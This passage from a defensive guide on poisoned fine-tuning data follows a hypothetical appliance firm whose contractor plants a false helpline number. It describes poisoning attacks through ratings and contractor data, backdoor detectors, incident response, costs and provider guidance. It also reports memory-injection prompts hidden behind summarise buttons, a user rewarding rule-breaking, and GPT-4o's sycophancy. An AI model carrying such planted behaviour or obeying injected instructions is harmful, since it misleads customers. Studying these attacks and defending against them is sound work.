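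Shared data collections are also vulnerable. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case at VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files. Someone had used a program to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. Some variants didn't run but still received the same classification as the original. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed that all the samples had the same compile time. This metadata revealed a connection that the altered code partly hid. Account creation dates might similarly reveal a connection between suspicious chats.

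Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a weaker example of data poisoning than people often assume. CNN (2016) reported that users could make it repeat anything by telling it to "repeat after me", which requires no training. Tay also picked up new language from conversations, and users got it to agree with hateful statements, but the report doesn't distinguish what Tay had learned from what it was repeating.

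The GPT-4o update is better evidence that ratings can change a widely used language model, although it was an accident. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. None of the attacks above shows that anyone has deliberately poisoned a deployed language model through its ratings.

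*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in the laboratory that an attacker can plant false information in a model just by writing prompts and rating its answers. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on a mixture of the attacker's ratings and ordinary ones. Before training, the model chose false financial news in 34 per cent of multiple-choice questions. About 100 malicious ratings were enough for a statistically significant increase, and the figure was still 73 per cent when the researchers mixed those 100 ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

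The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40 per cent of them malicious, the model did not repeat the false news or invented facts. With 5,000 malicious examples among 10,000, it did so in 16 per cent of answers. Insecure code was easier to implant. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, the model used an insecure setting in 60 per cent of its programs. Most of the experiments used a training method that learns from single ratings. When the model was trained on pairs of answers instead, it chose an invented fact in about 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 51 to 65 per cent when trained on single ratings. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the effects comparable.

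Even honest ratings are an unreliable guide to quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in commercial use, found that people seldom gave a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and often gave one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbot's developers did not train directly on predicted ratings and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers. Some users also reward harmful behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules.

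Filtering such examples out may not help much. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers used one million examples from Meta's chatbot to train a model that predicted which answers users would mark with a "Love" reaction. They used a simple safety classifier to remove examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this only marginally reduced the model's bias towards such answers. They left the examples in, partly to avoid introducing other biases.

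To limit malicious examples from any one contributor, Bursztein recommends either capping the number of examples per user or giving less weight to each further one. With a cap of five ratings per account per month, an attacker who wants to submit 100 needs 20 accounts, or one account and 20 months, so the firm also needs a lifetime cap. If each further rating counts half as much as the one before, an account's combined weight never exceeds that of two full-weight ratings.

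Attackers can respond by opening more accounts. Bursztein describes industry-wide rate limits as a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. The firm could apply the cap to groups of related accounts, such as those opened on the same day or using the same address, and ignore ratings from accounts that have never bought anything. These measures make the attack more expensive but don't prevent it, and they will exclude some real customers.

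It would also be safer to use ratings to choose which conversations a reviewer reads, but not which answers go into training. A reviewer who knows the products can then approve or rewrite the answer. According to the NSA guide, firms need to verify and validate their systems again each time they introduce new data or user feedback.

Reused conversations can also spread poison that is already in the model. In September, the assistant gives the false helpline number to customers who ask about the kettle. If the firm saves those chats as training examples, October's data will contain the number, with the firm's own chat system as its source. Removing writer 31's answers would then no longer remove every copy. The provenance record for a conversation should therefore include the version of the assistant that wrote the answers.

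### Responding to an incident

The firm should decide in advance who can halt training and how to reach that person. Bursztein recommends developing and testing an incident procedure before anyone needs it, including the controls to delay or stop processing. A confirmed false phone number is enough reason to halt training, but drift alarms alone are a poor reason because they are so common on clean data.

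When the October complaint arrives, the firm first freezes training, since the next scheduled run could produce another affected model. It should also block edits and deletions in the data store, so that nobody destroys evidence while trying to clean up.

Next, the firm traces which datasets and models are affected. Its records already connect writer 31's answers to the September and October models. It then has to look for anything produced with those models, including saved conversations, answers drafted for other datasets, and smaller models trained on their output. Searching these for the false number will find exact copies. If the firm suspects that writer 31 planted other faults, it should quarantine everything the two models wrote until someone has reviewed it.

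The firm should act before this search finishes, because customers may still be receiving the false number. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o problem in two stages. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The appliance firm can likewise block the false number in outgoing answers immediately while it restores the August model.

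The firm should then search its logs for customers who received the number and contact them, because some may have given their card details to whoever answered. They need to know what was wrong, when it happened and which number to use. The firm should also tell the labelling vendor, which may have sold writer 31's work to other clients. The firm may have legal reporting duties as well, depending on the country and on what the callers disclosed.

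The firm should not accuse anyone before it has evidence. Bursztein describes attackers who promoted legitimate content to hide their tracks or to get innocent people punished, so the phone number's owner may not be the attacker. Writer 31 may also have copied the number from a planted web page or had their account stolen.

Finally, the firm changes its checks. Bursztein recommends keeping a "golden dataset" of normal cases and known attacks that every new version must handle correctly before release. The kettle question belongs in that dataset permanently. The firm also adds the comparison with approved phone numbers to its screening, runs it on the whole archive, and confirms that it catches the 50 original examples, which are still in quarantine. After its own incident, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.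 The appliance firm can resume training once the person who ordered the freeze has seen the results of the new checks and approved the cleaned dataset.

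## What screening and monitoring cost

The appliance firm spends most of its budget for checks on staff time and very little on computing. For every training run, it has to operate the screens, review the flagged examples, update the records and test the new model. Writing the screening programs, setting up signed manifests, and compiling the approved phone numbers and release questions are one-time tasks, though a new base model means repeating some of them. Beyond this spending, releases are delayed while reviewers finish their work, and false alarms keep good examples out of training.

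### One month at the appliance firm

Of the large items, the LLM judge costs the least. If the 10,000 examples average 500 tokens, the judge reads 5 million tokens, and a 50-token verdict on each example adds 500,000 tokens of output. In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens, so the job costs \$10 for input and \$5 for output, or \$15 in total. Batch processing, for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, halves this. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 would cost \$30 at the standard rate.

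The actual cost will be somewhat higher. Sending 1,000 tokens of instructions and approved facts with every example adds \$20, although storing the repeated text for reuse can cut that to about \$2. Having the judge write 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict adds \$50. Models also divide text into tokens differently. *Claude Sonnet 5 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5 counts about 30 per cent more tokens for the same text than the model before it. With all these additions and no reuse of stored text, the judge would cost about \$110.

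The budget below keeps the \$15 figure. It assumes hourly costs, including overheads, of \$50 for reviewers and testers and \$100 for engineers, plus \$2.50 an hour to rent a GPU, the kind of chip that runs language models. It also assumes all the screens together produce the 244 flags calculated earlier for a screen with 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false positive rate.

| Monthly item | Assumption | Staff hours | Cost |
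|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 10,000 examples | 0 | \$15 |
| Gradient scores | 2 GPU-hours | 0 | \$5 |
| Reviewing flagged examples | 244 at 3 minutes each | 12.2 | \$610 |
| Reading unflagged examples | 180 at 1 minute each | 3.0 | \$150 |
| Second approval for releases from quarantine | 199 at 30 seconds each | 1.7 | \$83 |
| Running the screens, records and drift checks | Engineer | 6.0 | \$600 |
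| Release test | Tester | 4.0 | \$200 |
| Total | | 26.9 | \$1,663 |

Computing accounts for about 1 per cent of the total. If the initial set-up takes an engineer 120 hours, it costs \$12,000, or \$500 a month over two years. Having someone read all 10,000 examples instead, at a minute each, would take 167 hours a month and cost about \$8,300. A firm with only 500 examples could read them all in a little over eight hours, and should probably do that before paying anyone to build detectors.

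The false positive rate has the largest effect on the reviewers' workload.

| False positive rate | Clean examples flagged | All flags | Hours to review flags | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 50 | 95 | 4.8 | \$1,228 |
| 2 per cent | 199 | 244 | 12.2 | \$1,663 |
| 5 per cent | 498 | 543 | 27.2 | \$2,535 |

Adding another detector is therefore more expensive than its computing cost suggests. A second screen with its own 2 per cent false positive rate may cost a few dollars to run, but if its errors are independent of the first screen's, it flags another 195 clean examples, which take almost ten hours to review. The gradient method GradSentry is an extreme case. For the same computing cost, the firm's reviewers would have 18 minutes of extra work at its false positive rate on one public dataset and 53 hours at its rate on another.

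Most months' data will presumably contain no poison, but the firm will still have to pay reviewers to check false alarms. At the average false positive rates Zhao and colleagues measured on clean datasets, reviewing the flags from 10,000 clean examples would take about 14 hours for GradSentry, compared with 103 hours for GraCeFul and 133 hours for CUBE, both clustering methods.

Reviewing all 244 flagged examples and releasing the 199 clean ones costs \$693, or about \$3.50 for each clean example saved. The firm could instead delete every flagged example unread, and replacing some of the clean ones might cost less than reviewing them. But then nobody would learn that writer 31 wrote 45 of the deleted answers, and that writer would still be working for the vendor next month.

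Review need not delay the release much, because the firm can train without the flagged examples and read most of them later. It should read a few first to check for an attack. If 45 of the 244 flagged examples are poisoned, a random sample of 15 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned example, and takes 45 minutes to read. If reviewers find poison, the firm should stop and accept the delay.

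### Computing time

Hashing, format checks and word searches on 10,000 short examples need only an ordinary computer. Methods that run the examples through a model need a GPU, but published timings suggest that the GPU time is affordable for a dataset of this size.

*GradShield* (2026) describes a gradient method for finding examples that would weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence functions to find poisoned data in models that summarise text. *Token Buncher* (2025) compares the computing needed for short fine-tuning runs with that for full instruction tuning, which turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant.

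| Task | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GradSentry, 3,401 to 5,000 examples | 99 to 209 seconds | Zhao and colleagues |
| GraCeFul, same datasets | 194 to 584 seconds | Zhao and colleagues |
| CUBE, same datasets | 249 to 964 seconds | Zhao and colleagues |
| GradShield scores | About as long as one pass of fine-tuning | *GradShield* |
| Influence scores, model with 400 million parameters | Under an hour, after fine-tuning | *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* |
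| One short fine-tuning run | 1.0 to 1.8 GPU-hours | *Token Buncher* |
| Full instruction tuning | 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours | *Token Buncher* |

These timings come from different models and GPUs, so only the first three rows are directly comparable. At GradSentry's slowest reported speed, 50 milliseconds per example, screening the firm's data would take a little over eight minutes. The budget allows two hours because the model takes time to load and support conversations may be longer than the test questions.

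The gap in computation between methods widens as datasets grow. GradSentry scores each example separately, so ten times as much data takes ten times as long. GraCeFul may have to compare every example with every other, in which case ten times as much data requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. For 100,000 examples, a table of all the comparisons would take up about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

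Influence scores take more work than they appear to, because the firm must first train a model on the suspect data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* also uses the scores only as a first filter, keeping the 20 per cent of examples with the strongest influence for a second check based on their meaning. That would be 2,000 of the firm's examples, or 100 hours of work if people did the second check at three minutes each.

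A badly poisoned dataset may need more than one round of filtering and fine-tuning. *GradShield* reports that one round was enough when up to 30 per cent of the data was harmful. When 90 per cent was harmful, fewer than 15 per cent of the examples left after two rounds were candidates for removal.

Repeated training runs are affordable only if each run is short. Tracing unsafe answers to the contractor batch took four extra runs. At the times in the table, these would take 4 to 7 GPU-hours in total and cost less than \$20. Training 60 models, each without one writer's examples, would cost \$150 to \$275, not including testing. If each run were a full instruction tuning, the four extra runs would cost \$5,000 to \$25,600.

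### Effects on the quality of the model

Losing some clean data often does little harm. Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Accuracy after filtering was higher than with no defence in ten combinations and lower in six, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. The largest gain was 1.2 percentage points, which is too small to show that cleaning made the model better.

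CUBE reduced accuracy more. Its models were less accurate than the undefended ones in 14 of the 16 combinations. The average loss over all 16 was 1.8 points, and the largest was 4.9. Its recall and F1 scores imply that it discarded between 9 and 48 per cent of the clean examples. The amount discarded doesn't predict the loss of accuracy well, since the combination that lost 48 per cent of its clean data lost only one point of accuracy.

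One result from GraCeFul suggests that the filter isn't to blame for every loss of accuracy. On FreebaseQA, with a fixed sentence as the trigger, GraCeFul removed all the poisoned examples and no clean ones, yet accuracy fell from 62.3 to 54.6 per cent. In the same test, GradSentry left a training set that differed by about one example, and the model trained on it scored 62.4 per cent. Either training varied a great deal from one run to the next or the published figure is a mistake. If the new model is worse after filtering, the appliance firm should repeat the training run before abandoning the filter.

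Filtering can clearly improve a model when the unwanted data affects its general behaviour, as in Kowal and colleagues' test on volunteer-written conversations. But removing a targeted backdoor can't raise scores on ordinary tasks much, because the backdoor barely lowers them.

Average accuracy can also hide worse performance on rare subjects. If a filter removes 40 of the 50 examples about hearing-impaired customers, hardly any tests will detect the effect. The firm should count the removed examples by topic and product, which takes a few lines of code.

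### What organisations do and spend

No reliable public figure seems to exist for how many organisations screen their fine-tuning data or what they pay to do it. The closest evidence is about AI security in general, and much of it comes from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 31 per cent of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 per cent (about 7 per cent of all businesses) had security practices for AI risks and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, a third had no plans to introduce any. In an earlier government survey, summarised by Stedman, 64 per cent of the businesses were already using at least one type of AI, and 47 per cent had no specific arrangements for AI risks. The share that screens training data must be smaller than the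 share with any AI security practice, since many of these businesses only use finished products.

DSIT and the Home Office found that only 15 per cent of businesses reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers, from 12 per cent of the smallest firms to 48 per cent of large ones. A manager may also struggle to justify the expense of checking. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was zero, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Most of these incidents were phishing, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a poisoned model.

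Prices for outside help vary widely. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports what 48 providers said their most popular AI security services cost a typical customer. Of 236 services, 35 per cent were free and 37 per cent cost at least £50,000 a year. DSIT concludes that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That fits the free services, but a £50,000 subscription would cost the appliance firm more than its whole screening programme. The sample was also small and not statistically representative. Providers most often mentioned penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Such a test might reveal that an outsider can alter the training data, but it wouldn't find writer 31's answers.

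Claims about how common poisoning is deserve caution. Mitchell (2025) reports in *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning attacks* that 26 per cent of 3,001 security managers surveyed for IO, a compliance company, said poisoning had affected their organisation in the past year. Well-executed poisoning is hard to notice and even harder to distinguish from honest error, so it is unclear what these managers were counting. Vectra AI, a security vendor, states in *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning occurs.

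The same caution applies to cost estimates. tianpan.co cites "industry estimates" that infrastructure and operations add 15 to 30 per cent to the direct cost of training, but doesn't say how they were calculated. If a vendor claims that its product reduces poisoning risk by some percentage, the firm should ask for the recall, the false positive rate and the kind of poison used in the test, because it can't use the percentage in a budget without them.

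### Matching the effort to the risk

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), a survey of 139 practitioners, organisations used more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This is a reasonable instinct, but it is hard to put a number on. Suppose screening costs $C$ a year and prevents a share $s$ of poisoned releases, each of which would cost the firm $L$. Screening pays for itself if the yearly probability of such a release is at least

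$$p = \frac{C}{sL}.$$

The appliance firm spends about \$26,000 a year, including set-up. If screening prevents 80 per cent of poisoned releases and each would cost \$200,000 in compensation and lost business, the spending breaks even when the chance of a poisoned release is about 16 per cent a year. For an assistant that can issue refunds and could lose \$2 million, the break-even chance is about 1.6 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance, but the break-even figure depends heavily on what the model is allowed to do.

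It also depends on who can contribute. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023), based on a survey of 271 practitioners, found that research often assumes attackers have information they would seldom have in practice. A firm should therefore start by listing who can write or alter an example. The table gives one possible scheme. If the two middle columns point to different levels, the firm should use the higher one.

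| Level | Who can contribute | What the model does | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Named employees | Drafts text that an employee reads before use | Hashes, second approval, format and duplicate checks, comparison with approved facts |
| Standard | Contractors, data vendors, publishers of public datasets | Answers customers directly | Basic checks plus an LLM judge, samples from every writer, quarantine and a full release test |
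| High | Anyone with an account | Issues refunds, runs commands or gives advice that could injure someone | Standard checks plus gradient scores, limits per account and a person reading every outside example |

The appliance firm belongs at the high level because 6,000 of its examples come from customer transcripts. Reading all of them at a minute each would take 100 hours and add \$5,000 a month, three times the current budget. Using only 1,000 transcripts would cut the added cost to about \$830 a month. The firm would lose some variety but little protection, since Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data does little to reduce the effect of poisoned examples.

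A company can also reduce its possible loss directly, for example with a refund limit enforced by ordinary software that the model can't override. Such a limit costs little and still works if every screen has failed.

### Doing without fine-tuning

Another option is to give an untuned model good instructions and let it look up the firm's product information as it answers. According to a tianpan.co article, newer base models already do much of what firms used to fine-tune for, such as keeping a consistent tone and format. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. The article recommends comparing the fine-tuned model with a newer, untuned one on the firm's own task. In its example, a lead of 15 percentage points over last year's base model might shrink to three points over this year's.

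The cost of screening belongs in that comparison. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, a three-point advantage means 3,600 more correct answers a year. With annual security costs of \$26,000, the firm pays about \$7 for each additional correct answer. With a 15-point advantage, it pays about \$1.40. If the three-point advantage is mostly a matter of style, the firm should probably stop fine-tuning.

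It would still have data to protect. Vectra AI's list of poisoning targets includes the documents that models search and the information that agents receive from their tools. Some assistants also store notes about a user between conversations. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional instructions in these notes. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page.

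The appliance firm would therefore need source records and a second approval for its product pages too. This should be less work, because a few hundred pages written by its own staff are easier to check than 10,000 new examples a month. But an attacker could need only one altered page about the kettle, rather than 50 poisoned examples, to give customers the false helpline. Correcting that page would fix the answers without a new training run.

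## What AI providers and public agencies advise

Model providers, industry groups and governments all publish advice on poisoned training data. Some providers also check their customers' data automatically and can refuse to train or release a model. Customers can't opt out of these checks, but the checks are designed to detect a different problem from the one in the appliance firm's data.

### OpenAI's automatic checks

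OpenAI can reject a customer's training file. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message. It explains that the moderation system blocks a file if too many examples violate OpenAI's usage policies, or if the file is meant to make the model produce output that violates them.

After a fine-tuning run, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, propaganda, sexual content, and instructions for crime or self-harm. If too many test examples fail to meet the preset pass threshold for any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test examples.

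Both checks target content that breaks OpenAI's policies, not hidden triggers. The kettle answers would pass both, because a polite reply with a phone number doesn't violate any policy.

The file check has a good chance of catching a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because the backdoor's training examples are openly harmful. If the file check misses them, the model check probably won't detect the backdoor unless its test prompts happen to contain the trigger.

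Souly and colleagues also got poisoned data through OpenAI's service when they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. Writing in German breaks no rule, so the checks didn't fail. OpenAI may have changed its checks since.

Some users also complain about false alarms. *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that OpenAI rejected a clean file for GPT-4.1 mini and other models, although GPT-3.5 had accepted it. OpenAI's public moderation tool reportedly flagged nothing in the file, even at a very strict setting. In a reply, a user complains that OpenAI blocked a dataset a month after its owner had prepared it. These are anecdotes about files that other people can't inspect, so they don't show how often OpenAI rejects clean data.

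OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations and to set aside part of the training dataset for them. This is sensible for measuring quality, but false answers may become the reference answers, as described earlier. If the appliance firm set aside a random tenth of its data, that portion would include about 5 of the 50 kettle answers.

OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three copies. These help if the model starts to memorise its examples instead of learning from them. They cannot replace an older version known to be good, because each copy has already been trained on the whole dataset, including any poisoned examples.

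### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of products due for retirement, sets out how the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service.

| From | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

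Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI will retire fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on 23 October 2026. As of the 20 July 2026 entry, OpenAI's list of retirement dates did not include one for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini.

After 6 January, a customer who discovers poisoned training data won't be able to train a clean replacement on the service. The customer will have to go back to an earlier fine-tuned version, use an untuned model with better instructions, or block the bad answers with ordinary software. Anyone planning a final training run in December should screen that dataset especially thoroughly and keep an earlier version that passed a full release test.

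Some customers will also have to move their evaluations, because OpenAI is closing Evals, the platform where they store and run them. Existing evaluations become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the platform shuts down on 30 November, more than five weeks before the last day for fine-tuning.

Firms that want to continue fine-tuning will need another provider or an open-weight model. If they train an open-weight model on their own computers, as the appliance firm already does, no provider will inspect the training file or the resulting model. They will have to check for harmful content themselves, as well as for triggers and false facts, which OpenAI never checked for. But they will be able to use screens that need the model's activations or gradients.

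### Microsoft's checks

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar pair of checks for customers who fine-tune OpenAI models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It covers three older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft's software scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. After training, the software simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent.

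Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filter. This could be a problem for a firm whose transcripts often mention blades and burns. The sample error messages list the harm categories but not the offending examples, so a customer with 10,000 examples may need its own classifier to find them. Microsoft records only whether the model is deployable, so a customer can't tell from the records whether each month's model is closer to failing than the last.

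Like OpenAI's checks, these look for harmful content rather than triggers, which is their main limitation. Microsoft's trigger scanner, described earlier, is a separate research project.

Microsoft has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly, but not the other models on its platform, such as Anthropic's and open models from Hugging Face. It tells customers to run their own safety evaluations in either case. Its tools for this test models for the same kinds of harmful content, reproduction of protected material, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), but not for hidden triggers.

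Microsoft says that it doesn't use customer data to train shared models. One customer's poisoned file should therefore affect only that customer's model.

### AWS's recommendations

The AWS guidance on poisoning gives steps for customers to carry out themselves, and AWS rates the risk of ignoring it as high. Before training, customers should verify where their data came from, record who changed it, and look for outliers and incorrect labels. The appliance firm's monthly routine already includes many of the later steps, such as comparing model versions and preparing a rollback.

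AWS also recommends scanning the software libraries used for training, because an attacker could poison data through a compromised library. The appliance firm's hashes might not reveal this if the library altered the examples only after the training program verified the file.

Another step is to encrypt data and models in storage and in transit. This keeps out people without access, but it does not stop a contributor such as writer 31 from submitting false answers through the normal channel.

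The least clear step, "Use low-entropy classification cases", recommends alerts for unexpected output patterns. OWASP describes a technique called STRIP that may be based on a similar idea. It randomly alters an input many times and measures how much the model's predictions vary. If the input contains a trigger, the predictions typically stay the same, because the trigger determines them. This would work poorly for a support assistant, because a correct answer about a faulty kettle also contains the same phone number however the customer words the question.

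AWS refers to labels and classification, which suggests that it had classifiers in mind. It gives no figures for how much poisoned data its steps would catch.

### Anthropic's view of attackers and defenders

In its summary of the 250-document study, a research statement rather than instructions for customers, Anthropic concludes that poisoning may be more practical than people believed. It also concludes that defenders need methods that work even when the number of poisoned samples stays constant as the dataset grows.

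Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", mainly because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model. Attackers also have to get their text into the training data and make the poison survive later training and targeted defences. Anthropic used this argument to justify publishing the study, reasoning that a warning should help defenders more than attackers.

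The argument is weaker for an organisation that fine-tunes on bought data. A contractor already has a way into the dataset. Fine-tuning may also be the last training the model receives before release, so the poison wouldn't have to survive further training. And a contractor who delivers every month can adapt to the defender's checks. If the appliance firm rejects ten of a writer's answers in September, the writer can guess why and change the October batch.

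The firm can recover some of the advantage by rescreening old data with newer detectors. It could also correct writers' factual mistakes without telling them which screen flagged an answer or what score it received.

### The joint guide and NIST's taxonomy

Six agencies wrote the NSA guide: the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI in the United States, and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

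The agencies advise organisations to sanitize training data regularly, especially "prior to each and every training, fine-tuning" or other process that changes a model's parameters. They suggest filtering, sampling and normalization (converting data to a consistent form or scale).

The guide also calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" in a passage about companies that build foundation models, the large general models that other organisations adapt. Those companies have to filter text on the scale of the web. A firm with 10,000 examples can check every one, so the passage does not excuse it from doing so.

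The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data properly not to use it until a better system of trust exists. This may be the guide's most useful advice for a small firm, because it costs nothing to follow.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks and defences and gives researchers and security staff a common vocabulary, including the definition of data poisoning used earlier. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. NIST published this edition in March 2025, issued a corrected file in April, and in June noted another error to correct in a future update.

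### OWASP's two publications

OWASP has two relevant publications, and the better known is its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Poisoning fell from fourth to fifth place in the August 2026 edition. According to Invicti, a security company, excessive agency (giving a model more freedom to act than is safe) rose from sixth to third, which pushed supply chain risks and poisoning down one place each. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that practitioners worry less about poisoning. SC World links the revised list to the growing use of agents and of models that look up documents.

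Invicti also reports that the poisoning entry in OWASP's list now "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". OWASP's 2025 definition of poisoning already included fine-tuning data.

OWASP's page on development-time threats is more useful to someone designing a screen for poisoned data. OWASP warns that standard data quality checks aren't enough, because they are designed to catch accidental errors rather than deliberate changes. It recommends separate thresholds for removing examples and for investigating them. It also advises setting both thresholds by experiment and testing the screen on datasets known to contain poison.

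OWASP also tells defenders to protect the screening process itself. If writer 31 could edit the appliance firm's list of approved phone numbers, the false helpline would pass the routine's best check.

OWASP's list of detection methods includes Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), as well as spectral signatures and activation clustering. RONI measures how individual examples affect the model's performance so the defender can reject the damaging ones. It is suited to catching poison that makes a model worse in general. The kettle answers would probably pass, because they barely affect performance on other questions.

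OWASP compared its advice with international standards and reported that the ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data quality for machine learning, doesn't mention ways to detect malicious changes, and that ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems, covers data quality only briefly. A labelling vendor's certificate for either standard is therefore poor evidence that the vendor screens for poisoned data.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

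The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security was one of the main sources for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published in December 2025. Wired-Gov, a public-sector news service, later reported that the UK would soon update the code to match the standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

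The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It assigns both to several roles, three of which apply to the appliance firm. The firm is a developer because it adapts a model, a system operator because it puts the model into use, and a data custodian because it controls the data.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Check and sanitise it, and repeat this when revising the model after user feedback or continuous learning | |
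| Records | Document where public training data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | Include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date |
| Testing | Test every model before release, and repeat evaluations of models obtained from others | Use independent security testers, and treat a major update as a new model |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for signs of drift or poisoning |
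| Recovery | Prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |

ETSI advises developers to keep records of public training data because it expects them to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". A developer who later hears about a poisoned website can use the records to check whether any data came from it.

The appliance firm could meet all these requirements and still release a model with the kettle backdoor. It screened the data, documented its sources and tested the model, as the standard requires. It also recorded who wrote each answer, which goes beyond ETSI's minimum. If it had recorded only a source and a date, it could have traced the false number to the vendor's batch but not to writer 31.

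### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, unlike the guides and standards above. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased output affects later results. A separate article on data governance covers where training data comes from.

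The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

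An assistant that answers questions about kettles probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it. If the firm also fine-tuned a model to rank job applicants, that model probably would be covered. ETSI notes that an operator who changes a system can become a provider under the Act, so the firm couldn't assume that the base model's developer would carry all the legal duties.

### How the advice compares

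A dash in the table means that the guidance described above gives no specific instruction on the point.

| Source | Screening before training | Provenance | Model testing | Monitoring | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automatic block for policy violations | — | Automatic check in 13 categories, plus the customer's own tests | — | Automatic checks apply to all users of the service |
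| Microsoft | Automatic block for four kinds of harmful content | — | Simulated conversations, plus the customer's own tests | — | Automatic checks apply to the models covered |
| AWS | Look for outliers and wrong labels | Verify sources and log changes | Compare with earlier versions | Data drift and unusual output | No |
| NSA guide | Sanitize before every run | Signed record of sources and changes | Repeat after new data or feedback | Inputs and outputs | No |
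| OWASP | Look for anomalies, using tested thresholds | Record sources, versions and hashes | Adversarial tests before deployment | Changes to data and deployed models | No |
| ETSI | Check and sanitise | Document public data | Test before release | Log activity, and preferably analyse it | Only if a contract or law requires it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against poisoning where appropriate | — | — | Consistent performance throughout the system's life | Yes, for high-risk systems from the dates above |

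AWS and the public guidance recommend broadly the same sequence: establishing where the data came from, checking it before training, testing the resulting model, and monitoring it in use. OpenAI and Microsoft automate part of the checking and testing, but only for harmful content.

### Where the advice conflicts

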